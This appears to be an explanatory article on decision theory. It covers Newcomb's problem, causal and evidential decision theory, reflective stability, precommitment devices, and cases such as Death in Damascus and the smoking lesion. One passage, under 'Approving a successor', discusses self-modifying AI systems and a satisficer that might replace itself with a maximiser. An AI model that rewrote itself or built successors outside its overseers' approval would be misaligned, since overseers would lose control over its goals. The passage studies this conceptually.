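# Reflective Stability in Decision Theory: Causal and Logical Decision Theories and the Role of Precommitment

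## What is Newcomb's problem, and how do causal and evidential decision theory answer it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. A decision theory is a particular rule for selecting an act based on the agent's beliefs and desires. Such a rule is reflectively stable if an agent who uses it to choose her future rule has no reason to choose one that would have her act differently.

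Philosophers most often doubt the stability of causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act one would most like to learn that one had chosen. Followers of a newer family, the logical decision theories, choose the output of a decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure. Followers of CDT and EDT usually act alike, because most acts are evidence only of what they cause. They choose differently in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted the agent's choice.

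### Expected utility and dominance

Followers of both theories maximise expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If a dollar is worth one unit to the agent, a fair coin flip for 20 dollars or nothing has an expected utility of 10. For longer problems one lists the states the world might be in, S₁, S₂ and so on, and adds up:

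EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why the formula needs the words "if A" with a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a similar case. Passing is worth 5 without study and 1 with it, and failing is worth −2 without study and −8 with it, so not studying is better whether he passes or fails. But studying raises the chance of passing from 20 to 90 per cent. When the outcomes are weighted by their probabilities given each choice, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

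The student misused dominance reasoning. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. Choosing the dominant act makes sense as long as the states do not depend on the act, but in the student's argument they do. CDT and EDT disagree about which kind of dependence invalidates the argument. Evidential decision theorists require the states to be probabilistically independent of the act, so that learning which act the agent chose would not change the probability of any state, while causal decision theorists require that the act not influence the states.

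### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

Before she came in, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it. If he expected her to take both, he left it empty. He is right 99 per cent of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and he has now gone. The agent knows all this. To keep the sums simple, she cares only about the money, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her. Her possible takings, in dollars, are these:

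| | Opaque box full (he predicted one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (he predicted two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| She takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An EDT agent reads "P(S if A)" as an ordinary conditional probability, written P(S | A): how likely the state is, given that she does A. Her taking one box would be strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it. So the chance of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. The sums, which also appear in Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002), are:

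One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate than this. If he is right with probability r, the expected value of one-boxing is 1,000,000r and that of two-boxing is 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r. One-boxing is therefore better whenever r is above 0.5005, which is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The philosopher David Lewis gave this threshold in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) and remarked that it is not a very high standard.

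A CDT agent rejects those weights. The predictor packed the box before she arrived, and nothing she does now will put money in or take it out. She therefore uses a single probability, q, that the opaque box is full, and keeps it the same for both acts:

One box: q × 1,000,000

Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 whatever q is. At q = 0.5, she compares 501,000 with 500,000. If she has already concluded that she will take both boxes, and she trusts the predictor's record, she will put q at about 0.01 and compare 11,000 with 10,000.

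Both calculations give two-boxing an expected payoff of 11,000, but the agents compare it with different figures. The EDT agent compares it with the 990,000 she would expect on learning that she had taken one box. The CDT agent compares it with the 10,000 she would expect if she left the visible thousand behind and the opaque box remained just as likely to be empty as before.

Dominance reasoning also supports CDT's answer, since the lower row of the table beats the upper row in each column. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who helped to pack the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the agent better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows the advice before seeing the signal. An evidential decision theorist can accept all this and still deny that dominance applies, because the two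 columns are not probabilistically independent of the act.

The predictor can also follow this reasoning, so EDT agents usually leave with a million and CDT agents with a thousand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis attributes this result to a predictor who rewards irrationality.

### Conditioning and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that makes the two readings of "if" exact. Someone who sees a barometer's needle drop should expect a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down should not. The first person conditions on the needle's position, while the second performs what Pearl calls an intervention, which he writes with the operator *do*.

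In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an intervention using a graph with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. They cut every arrow leading into the node for the agent's act, set the act to *a*, and recalculate the variables it affects, directly or indirectly. All other variables stay unchanged.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) models Newcomb's problem with the agent's predisposition as a cause of both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the box's contents and the act together determine the payoff. The intervention do(one box) cuts the link from predisposition to act, so the act carries no information about the predisposition, and the chance of a full box stays at q. Conditioning on one-boxing leaves the link in place, so the act is still evidence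 about the predisposition and, through it, about the contents of the box.

With E for expected value and U for utility, the two theories are:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U | a)

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U | do(a))

CDT is older than this notation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed the essential step in a 1972 letter to Lewis. He suggested replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one box." Because the act does not cause the prediction, this probability equals the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and it does not change when the agent considers taking both boxes. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978.

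Lewis's 1981 version uses "dependency hypotheses" instead of conditionals. Each hypothesis K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She divides her probability among these hypotheses and chooses the act A with the highest sum of P(K) × U(K and A) over all K. The weight P(K) is not conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two hypotheses, "the box is full whatever I do" and "the box is empty whatever I do", with weights q and 1 − q, so the sum is the same as the one above. Pearl's, Stalnaker's and Lewis's methods can differ in unusual cases but agree on Newcomb's problem.

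The two kinds of "if" also differ outside Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she picked up the $1 bill, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000 each. But if she had picked up the $1 bill instead of the $100 bill, with nothing else different, she would just have been poorer. Lewis distinguished the two camps in Newcomb's problem by which of two conditionals they find persuasive, though both can be true. One-boxers think, "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers think that if they took only one, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both.

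### A copy and a lesion

Newcomb's problem has given its name to a class of decision problems. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a problem belongs to this class when the agent's act is evidence about the world beyond what the act causes. A predictor or a copy of the agent can create this situation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The players are identical deterministic agents and know it. A CDT agent treats the probability p that her copy cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is worth 2p to her and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so she defects. Her copy does too, and each gets 1. An EDT agent reasons that her copy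 will make the same choice she does, so she compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a Newcomb problem for each prisoner. In his version, each player may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other does not take the thousand. The other player takes the predictor's place, since one good way to predict what someone will do is to build a replica of her, put it in the same situation and watch.

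The copy can be inexact, but how close it must be depends on the payoffs. If the other player matches the agent's choice with probability m, then with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs an EDT agent expects 2m from cooperating and 3 − 2m from defecting. It therefore cooperates only if m is above 0.75. At 90 per cent, a figure they mention, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

A separate question is how many real dilemmas have this feature. Lewis thought prisoner's dilemmas were the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems and "deplorably common in real life." *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) gives a contrasting case, in which two players, Alice and Sue, know little about how the other makes decisions. It argues that their situation is unlike the standard Newcomb problem and that each should defect.

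The smoking lesion problem, which involves no predictor or copy, is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives them fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Tobacco companies promoted a similar story in the 1950s, with a gene in place of the lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, escaping the cancer is worth 1,000,000, and she cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

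If smokers in her world have the lesion and non-smokers lack it, the figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent calculates that refraining is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and smoking is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so she refrains. A CDT agent notes that smoking will not change her chance of cancer, whatever that chance is, and smokes for the extra 1,000. Many people drawn to one-boxing find the EDT agent's abstinence absurd, because she gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news about something she cannot change. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news" and took it as a reason for a causal theory.

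Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion works by making people want to smoke, and the agent can presumably notice whether she wants to. Once she has taken this desire (the "tickle") into account as evidence about the lesion, smoking gives her no further evidence, the conditional probabilities are equal, and an EDT agent smokes too. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, go further and call the problem "badly confused". If everyone in the agent's world followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The case is therefore a poor test of what EDT agents would do, but it still shows clearly what an agent has to believe for the two formulas to give different answers.

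### Precommitment

Precommitment means acting now to fix what one will do later, whatever one then prefers. The standard example is Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he stopped his crew's ears with wax. Because he knew the song would change what he wanted, he also told them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go.

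The economist Robert Strotz used lines from that story as the epigraph to a mid-1950s paper on how people plan their spending over time. Someone may prefer 110 dollars in thirty-one days to 100 dollars in thirty, but take the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day comes. Strotz showed that a person who doesn't discount the future at a constant rate is liable to abandon her own plans in this way, even if she learns nothing new. If she foresees this, she can plan only what she expects her later self to carry out, or she can precommit. Strotz said he precommitted himself by taking his annual salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so.

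Thomas Schelling, another economist, studied a different use of the same device. In a 1956 essay on bargaining, he described a man who would like to pay 16,000 dollars for a house that is worth 20,000 to him. Telling the seller that 16,000 is his limit will not work, because the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than 16,000, and forfeits 5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than 21,000 in total, so he can truthfully say that he would refuse it. His preferences are the same before and after the bet. He binds himself because the seller will find out and lower the price.

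## What does it mean for a decision theory to be reflectively stable?

Schelling's house buyer would not need his bet if the seller could see that he follows a rule of never paying more than 16,000 dollars. But he would have to choose that rule before the bargaining began. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, so a general enough decision theory applies to it. He called a sequence of decision problems a "world". In some worlds, an agent who uses her current rule to choose a rule for the whole sequence will pick one that conflicts with it. If she picks her current rule, that rule is self-recommending for that world.

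### Judging a rule by its own standard

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, defines the terms needed to apply Skyrms's idea. A decision problem consists of an agent's probabilities, her utilities and the acts open to her. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns one available act to every decision problem, so it describes how someone would behave in any situation. A *perspective* is one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, used to compare strategies.

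To test whether a rule is self-recommending, one first lists the comprehensive strategies its followers might carry out. There may be several, since a rule can allow more than one act when acts tie. One then ranks all comprehensive strategies from a given perspective, including those no follower would carry out. The ranking uses the rule's own measure, which is evidential expected utility for EDT and causal expected utility for CDT. The rule is self-recommending from that perspective if no strategy ranks higher than its followers' strategies.

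Meacham does not expect any rule to pass from every perspective. Suppose an agent has seen a coin land heads, and knows she will forget this before someone offers her a bet on it. The bet costs 6 dollars and pays 10 if the coin landed heads. Without the memory, she will put the chance of heads at one half, value the bet at 5 − 6 = −1, and decline. Now, she values accepting at 10 − 6 = 4 and declining at 0, so she would rather be someone who always bets on heads. But her later beliefs cause the problem, and a different decision rule would only happen to compensate for them. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update by conditionalization, which means replacing each probability with their old probability conditional on what they have learned.

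Changes in what the agent wants cause a similar problem. Someone who now cares about the happiness of sentient beings may expect to care only about money one day. By her present values, a lifetime of promoting happiness is better than what she will do, however well her rule serves the values she has at the time. So Meacham also requires that the agent expect her utilities to stay the same, which excludes cases like that of Ulysses.

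The remaining condition is that the agent see a negligible chance of breaking her own rule. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. If an evening there without drinking is worth 5 to her, an evening at home 3, and an evening of drinking −20, she should stay at home. Yet "go to the bar and don't drink" ranks above staying at home as a strategy, because strategies are ranked by how good it would be to follow them. The two answers differ only because she expects to lapse.

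Without these conditions, a rule could fail because of bad memory, shifting tastes or weak will. Even with them, Meacham finds that CDT and EDT each fail in some cases. An EDT agent does badly if she sees into both boxes before choosing, and a CDT agent does badly in a certain infinite series of offers. Meacham takes this as an initial reason to look for another rule, though further argument might defeat that reason.

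### Plans and later choices

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, approaches the question through Strotz's problem of people who abandon their own plans. An agent like Ulysses, who foresees a change of mind and gives something up to prevent it, does worse than one who simply sticks to her resolution. Yudkowsky thinks it better still for an agent not to need resolution, because her way of deciding gives the same answer whether she decides early or late. He calls such an agent's decisions dynamically consistent.

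Four gambles, which Yudkowsky uses to illustrate a paradox named after the economist Maurice Allais, show how an agent can lack this property:

A: a 33/34 chance of 2,500 dollars

B: 2,400 dollars for certain

C: a 33/100 chance of 2,500 dollars

D: a 34/100 chance of 2,400 dollars

Many people prefer B to A but C to D, even though C is the same as a 34/100 chance of playing A, and D is the same as a 34/100 chance of playing B. Yudkowsky imagines a game in which someone rolls a hundred-sided die at noon and ends the game if it shows more than 34. Otherwise, a switch determines at 12:05 whether the player gets A or B. The switch starts at B. Before noon the player faces C or D and prefers C, so she pays a penny to set the switch to A. If the game continues after the roll, she faces A or B and prefers B, so she pays another penny to set the switch back, and has spent two cents to end up with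 the original setting.

An EDT agent can also abandon a plan, though her probabilities and utilities are in perfect order. In Yudkowsky's "Newcomb's Soda", experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates a subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and anyone who drinks it will receive a million dollars after the study. The other creates a subconscious desire for vanilla and earns nothing. The subjects don't know which soda they drank. Each then picks an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra 1,000 dollars. Of earlier subjects who ate chocolate, 90 per cent had drunk the chocolate soda, and the figure for vanilla is the same. The tickle defence is no help here, since the agent cannot notice the desire. When she stands in front of the ice cream, her sums are:

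Chocolate: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

Vanilla: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

She eats chocolate. But if she could bind herself before drinking, her choice would not be evidence about which soda she would get. Chocolate would then be worth 500,000 and vanilla 501,000, so she would bind herself to vanilla. A CDT agent prefers vanilla both before and after drinking.

In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent would bind herself beforehand to an act she will later reject. Whether this makes her dynamically inconsistent is disputed, and Yudkowsky sets out the argument that it does not. Like Schelling's buyer, she never changes her mind about which outcomes she prefers, and she always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. Binding herself early affects what the predictor puts in the box, but a choice made after he has filled it does not. She is therefore making two decisions with different effects, and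 her preferences have not reversed. Yudkowsky himself would count them as the same decision, because someone who takes one box gets the same payoff no matter when she decided to take it. A causal decision theorist has little reason to accept that criterion, since it ignores the difference between causing a payoff and merely receiving it.

Yudkowsky avoids the dispute by using a broader notion. He calls a decision algorithm *reflectively inconsistent* whenever an agent who uses it wishes she had a different one. The agent may be a program that can rewrite its own code, or a person considering decision theories who can only regret the one she has. By this definition, CDT is reflectively inconsistent because an agent who uses it and looks ahead to Newcomb's problem would rather have an algorithm that takes one box, whether or not her preferences reverse.

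He also holds that every dynamically inconsistent agent is reflectively inconsistent, because she wishes her future algorithm would decide differently. This follows from his definitions, but it depends on a broad use of "algorithm". The agent who will one day care only for money also wishes her later self would choose differently, and Meacham would not attribute that to a fault in her decision rule.

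An agent can be reflectively inconsistent even if she has no plan that she would later abandon. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that offers an agent box A, which contains 1,000 dollars, or box B, which contains 2,000. It monitors her thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she picks a box by alphabetical order. If she can edit her own code, she will add an exception for this choice. She wishes for a different algorithm, so she is reflectively inconsistent. Yudkowsky does not think this counts against maximising expected utility. He treats reflective inconsistency as a sign of irrationality only in problems he considers fair, where the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how she reached the decision.

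### Approving a successor

An AI system that could rewrite itself or build another would face Skyrms's question in practice. The entry *Reflective stability* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, distinguishes two properties that such a system might have. An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it would approve a successor that resembles it in that respect. It is reflectively stable in that respect if it would build *only* such successors.

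The entry illustrates the difference between reflective consistency and reflective stability with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough. Suppose its threshold is 10, building another satisficer has an expected utility of 12, and building a maximiser has an expected utility of 30. Both options pass. The satisficer is consistent because it can approve building another satisficer, but it isn't stable because it may equally well replace itself with a maximiser. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips will try to build only agents that care about paperclips. Its goal is reflectively stable, which shows that a stable feature need not be a good one.

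The qualification "in some respect" also helps clarify Meacham's exclusions. The agent who expects to come to value money is unstable with respect to her values, but she might still keep her method of pursuing them.

Meacham's test is closer to consistency than to stability in the wiki's sense, because a self-recommending rule may tie with others for first place. This difference matters less for CDT, EDT and the logical decision theories than for the satisficer. Agents who follow those theories maximise, so they have reason to give up a rule only for one they rank higher. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly use "unstable under reflection" and "not self-recommending" for the same failing.

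### A working definition

These ideas can be combined in one definition. A decision theory is *reflectively stable* if its followers, judging by that theory, would not replace it with a rule that acts differently. Whether they would depends on the problems they expect, on the beliefs they start from and on the changes they are able to make. To write this down, let D be a set of decision problems, B a starting belief state and M a set of rules that the agent could adopt. For any rule R, let V(R) be the expected utility of her acting on R throughout D, calculated from B in the way that theory T prescribes. Then T is reflectively stable relative to D, B and M if

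V(T) ≥ V(R) for every rule R in M.

A tie gives her no reason to switch, so T still counts as stable. Meacham's three conditions still apply, and the agent must also value a rule only for the acts it leads to. Yudkowsky describes a causal decision theorist so proud of his way of thinking that no bribe could make him give it up, and calls this agent reflectively consistent "only trivially".

Whether a theory is stable depends on the set of problems considered. CDT is stable in Newcomb's Soda and EDT is not, while the reverse is true in the standard Newcomb's problem if the forecast has not yet been made. A claim that a theory is stable, without specifying the problems, therefore has to cover all the problems its followers might face, or at least all the fair ones.

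The starting beliefs matter because whether a rewrite looks good depends on what the agent thinks it will affect. A CDT agent who believes that the predictor has not yet studied her will judge a rule of taking one box to be far better than her own, but if she believes that he has already filled the box, she will judge the same rule to be $1,000 worse.

In their formal treatment, *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. They add that such a claim has to be relative to a specific space of possible modifications. They also need to assume fairness, since otherwise the environment could penalize an agent for staying as she is.

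It is much easier to prove that a theory is unstable than that it is stable. A proof of instability needs only one problem and one rule that the agent prefers, while a proof of stability has to cover every rule in M. Yudkowsky compares CDT with a patched version that differs only in taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent prefers the patched version to CDT, which is enough to show that CDT is unstable. Yudkowsky does not predict that she would adopt the patch, because she might like some third rule even more.

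More than one decision theory may be reflectively stable. According to *Reflective degree of freedom*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, two rules seem to be reflectively consistent: updateless decision theory, a logical decision theory, and "son-of-CDT", the rule a CDT agent would adopt if she could rewrite herself freely. If so, a lack of reflective stability can count against a theory, but reflective stability alone cannot identify the correct one.

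### Decision instability

Philosophers also call CDT "unstable" for a different reason, which concerns a single choice. A choice involves *decision instability* if, whichever available act the agent expects to do, she would then rate some other act higher. The usual example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper took from an old story. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Death will go to the city listed in his book, which was written weeks ago from a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will die if Death is waiting in the city he chooses.

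Give survival a value of 100, as *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* does, and death a value of 0. For a CDT agent:

Stay: 100 × P(Death is in Aleppo)

Flee: 100 × P(Death is in Damascus)

CDT tells him to go wherever Death is less likely to be, so its advice changes when the probability that Death is in Aleppo passes one half. But his decision is evidence about where Death is. Suppose the book is right 99 per cent of the time. Once he has decided to flee, he thinks it 99 per cent likely that Death is in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth 1 and staying is worth 99. If he then decides to stay, fleeing is worth 99 and staying is worth 1. An EDT agent avoids this problem because he values each act on the assumption that he does it. Both acts are worth 1 to him, so he can choose between the cities on other grounds.

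Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a fault in CDT. Gibbard and Harper thought that "the strangeness lies in the cases", since any reason the man has to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to stay in Damascus. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, objects that a permission is not genuine if it disappears once one acts on it. Gallow also proves that, given some modest assumptions, a theory whose advice does not shift in this way must violate a causal form of the sure-thing principle. That principle allows an agent to ignore any possibility that her choice does not affect and in which her options are equally good.

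However that dispute is settled, the man in Damascus need not want a different decision theory. Suppose he could have chosen a rule before Death filled in the appointment book. Whether the rule was to go to Aleppo or to stay in Damascus, Death would have been waiting for him there. Either rule is worth 1, which is also what he can expect from CDT, so CDT is reflectively stable relative to this problem and these rules, even though his choice is unstable. If he could also choose to follow a coin toss that Death could not predict, that rule would be worth 50, and CDT would no longer be reflectively stable.

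Newcomb's problem is the reverse. A CDT agent who expects to take both boxes values taking both at 11,000 and taking one at 10,000, so she still wants both. If she expected to take one, the values would be 991,000 and 990,000, and she would again want both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two-boxing the only "self-ratifying" option, meaning the only one that still looks best to an agent who assumes she will take it. Her decision is stable, yet beforehand she would have paid to be bound to taking only one box. Likewise, EDT in its standard form never produces decision instability, but an EDT agent in Newcomb's Soda would still prefer a rule that made her eat vanilla.

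Decision instability arises within a single choice, when expecting to perform an act changes how an agent ranks her options. A failure of reflective stability arises when she compares whole rules in advance and finds one that would serve her better. An agent can face either problem alone, but a small change to the story can produce both. The Alignment Forum's entry *Death in Damascus* adds a ticket that costs 1 dollar and pays 11 if the man survives. If his deliberation settles at even odds between the two cities, he will value the ticket at 5.50 and buy it, although he is almost certain to die. Before Death filled in his appointment book, the man would have put his chance of surviving at 1 per cent and committed himself not to buy.

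In the 2009 preprint of *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham describes a version in which the man is in the desert, tired and thirsty, an hour's walk from either city and five hours before nightfall. Jackals will eat him if he is still outside after dark, which would be a much worse death. If he follows CDT, he walks towards one city until his own steps convince him that Death is waiting there, then turns back towards the other until the same thing happens. He keeps this up until he has only just enough time to reach the nearer city. Since he can foresee the four wasted hours, he would rather pick a city at the start and bind himself to walk straight there.

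## Why would a causal decision theorist pay to bind herself before Newcomb's problem?

A CDT agent can foresee that she will take both boxes and will probably find only a thousand dollars. If she learns of the problem before the predictor studies her, then by her own theory she should try to prevent this. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit herself to one-boxing at that point should do so. The commitment's value to her depends on when she can make it.

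### One offer on three days

Suppose the predictor studies the agent and fills the boxes on Tuesday, and the agent chooses on Wednesday. Someone sells a device that will make its owner take only the opaque box, whatever she then prefers. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the person has the device.

Installing the device on Monday would cause her to take one box on Wednesday and cause the predictor to expect this. CDT counts both effects, so she values having the device at $990,000 and going without it at $11,000, and she should pay up to $979,000 for it. An EDT agent compares the same two figures when she chooses on Wednesday. The CDT agent uses them on Monday because her actions then can still change what goes into the opaque box.

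By Tuesday night the predictor has gone, and the device can no longer affect what is in the opaque box. Even if she got it for free, it would now cost her 1,000, so if she already had it, she would pay up to 1,000 to get rid of it. If she is free to choose on Wednesday, she takes both boxes for the same reason.

The price she would pay for the device on Monday reflects both a gain and a loss. The device raises the chance of a full box from 1 to 99 per cent, which is worth 980,000, but it also makes her leave the visible 1,000 behind. After Tuesday the device can no longer affect whether the box is full, so only the loss remains. She prefers more money to less on all three days, so the price changes only because the device's effects do.

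If the predictor is right with probability r, the device is worth 2,000,000r − 1,001,000 on Monday. This is positive when r is above 0.5005, the same threshold above which an EDT agent takes one box. She should want the device even if she is unsure that it is Monday, provided the probability t that the predictor has yet to study her is above 1/980. With r = 0.99, the device gains her 979,000 with probability t and loses her 1,000 with probability 1 − t.

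She does need to know what kind of predictor she will meet. Schwarz imagines a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes from the demon. If the demon is also right 99 per cent of the time, an agent with the device can expect 11,000 and an agent without it 991,000. An agent who thought she was equally likely to meet the predictor or the demon would expect to lose 500 by installing the device. Schwarz sees no reason to think she is more likely to meet one than the other. A commenter on the post replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons of this kind are rare.

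### Burgess's two stages

In *The Newcomb problem*, Burgess (2004) treats the prediction and the choice as effects of a common cause, which might be the state of the agent's brain when the predictor examines her. His solution is that she should commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor has gathered the necessary information, because she can still influence the prediction. After that, she should take both boxes.

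Burgess supports two-boxing at the later stage with an argument about evidence. An EDT agent expects 990,000 from one-boxing because she puts the chance of a full box at 99 per cent, but she would have the evidence for that probability only if she took one box, and she is still deliberating. On the evidence she actually has, the box is equally likely to be full whichever act she considers, so she should expect 1,000 more from taking both. This will not persuade evidential decision theorists, who think one should evaluate an act by supposing that one does it.

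Burgess's dividing line can fall well before the predictor fills the boxes. If the predictor finishes examining the agent at noon and fills the boxes at six, a commitment device she secretly installs at three is useless. Some agents never have an early stage. Meacham describes a predictor who makes his forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent who faces him will usually end up with a thousand dollars, however good she is at binding herself.

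It is less clear what committing oneself involves. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin that would make her ill for a day, and to drink it the next afternoon. She does not have to drink it to keep the money, so by the afternoon she has no reason to. Burgess concludes that in both problems one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

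This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a resolution will be enough. Suppose the agent resolves on Monday to take one box, her resolution will hold with probability h, and the predictor foresees what she will do as accurately as ever. The resolution is then worth

h × 990,000 + (1 − h) × 11,000,

so every percentage point of firmness adds 9,790. But if she is certain to follow CDT on Wednesday, h is zero and the resolution gains her nothing. *When to take one box, when to take two* makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem that people can reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes, even if they had made up their minds before. A bond has to remove that freedom.

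Meacham separates two ideas of binding. In the first, the agent has extra willpower and always carries out her plans. In the second, she has an extra act that takes her straight to the outcome her plan would have produced. Willpower does not help an agent who always follows her decision theory, since she cannot carry out a plan that violates it. She needs the extra act, which here is the device. Schwarz compares using it to turning one's future self into an automaton. The bound agent takes one box on Wednesday as a result of the decision she made on Monday.

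### Three kinds of regret

Suppose nobody offered the agent a device, and she took both boxes and found a thousand dollars. She may well wish she had been able to bind herself on Monday. CDT supports that wish, because binding herself would very probably have caused the predictor to fill the box.

She may also wish that she were a different kind of agent. James Joyce, who defends CDT, gives an example in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). Irene, who left the thousand and became rich, asks Rachel, who took it, whether she wishes she were like Irene. Rachel admits that she does, but Joyce writes that she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice." Irene's options were a million or slightly more, while Rachel's were a thousand or nothing.

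But the CDT agent does not think taking both boxes was a mistake. The opaque box was empty before she touched it, so if she had left the thousand, she would have got nothing. If it had been full, taking both would have given her 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000.

An EDT agent may come to regret the act itself. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that it is irrational to make a decision one foresees regretting. In his example, Mary can take box A alone or boxes A and B. Box B holds 1 dollar, and box A holds 10 dollars if a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time expected her to take it alone. She types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before anyone acts on her instruction. As an EDT agent, she values box A alone at 9 dollars and both boxes at 2, so she types "A". But she knows before she types that once she sees the contents, she will value both boxes at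 a dollar more than box A alone, whether box A is full or empty. A CDT agent types "both" and has no such regret.

Arntzenius's test requires the value an agent now gives an act to equal the average of the values she expects to give it later. Schwarz disputes that EDT fails a test of this kind. In his post *Desire Reflection*, he proves that an agent who updates normally satisfies a closely related principle, which says that on the supposition that she will later value an act at x, she values it at x now. Mary satisfies this version because, on the supposition that she will see an empty box A, she already values taking it at nothing. The case against EDT therefore depends on which version a rational agent must satisfy.

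CDT passes Arntzenius's test even though its followers would pay for a bond, because the test compares the value of one act at two times, and installing the device is a different act from taking one box. On Monday, the CDT agent already thinks that taking both boxes on Wednesday will be better than taking one, whatever the prediction is. She would most like the predictor to expect one-boxing with 99 per cent probability and then to take both boxes herself, which would be worth 991,000. If she cannot fool the predictor, the device gets her within 1,000 of that.

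### The bond a smoker would refuse

In the smoking lesion problem, the matching offer is a device that would stop the agent from smoking. If p is her chance of escaping cancer, her expected payoff is p × 1,000,000 with the device and p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 without it. A CDT agent turns the device down, and she would do the same however early it was offered, because nothing she does can affect whether she has the lesion.

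| When the offer comes | Value of a bond to take one box | Value of a bond not to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor studies her | 979,000 | −1,000 |
| After he has filled the boxes | −1,000 | −1,000 |

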